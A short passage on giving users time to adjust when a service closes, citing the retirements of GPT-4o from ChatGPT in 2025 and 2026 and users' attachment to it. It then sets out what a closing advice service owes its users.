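People also need time to adjust. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, then restored it for paying subscribers after protests. Some of them had asked for more time to move their work to other models (OpenAI, 2026). The company retired it from ChatGPT again in February 2026, with about two weeks' notice. By then only 0.1% of users chose it on a given day, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes users so attached to the model that they tried to build their own versions. A small number of users can also depend heavily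 on an advice service, though for a different reason, such as needing help with a benefits appeal.

An advice service that closes should finish its open cases or hand them to somebody who will, and give users a copy of their advice. It should also keep enough records to contact users if someone later finds an error in that advice. A dangerous fault can justify closing without notice, but the page that replaces the service should still give a phone number that somebody answers.
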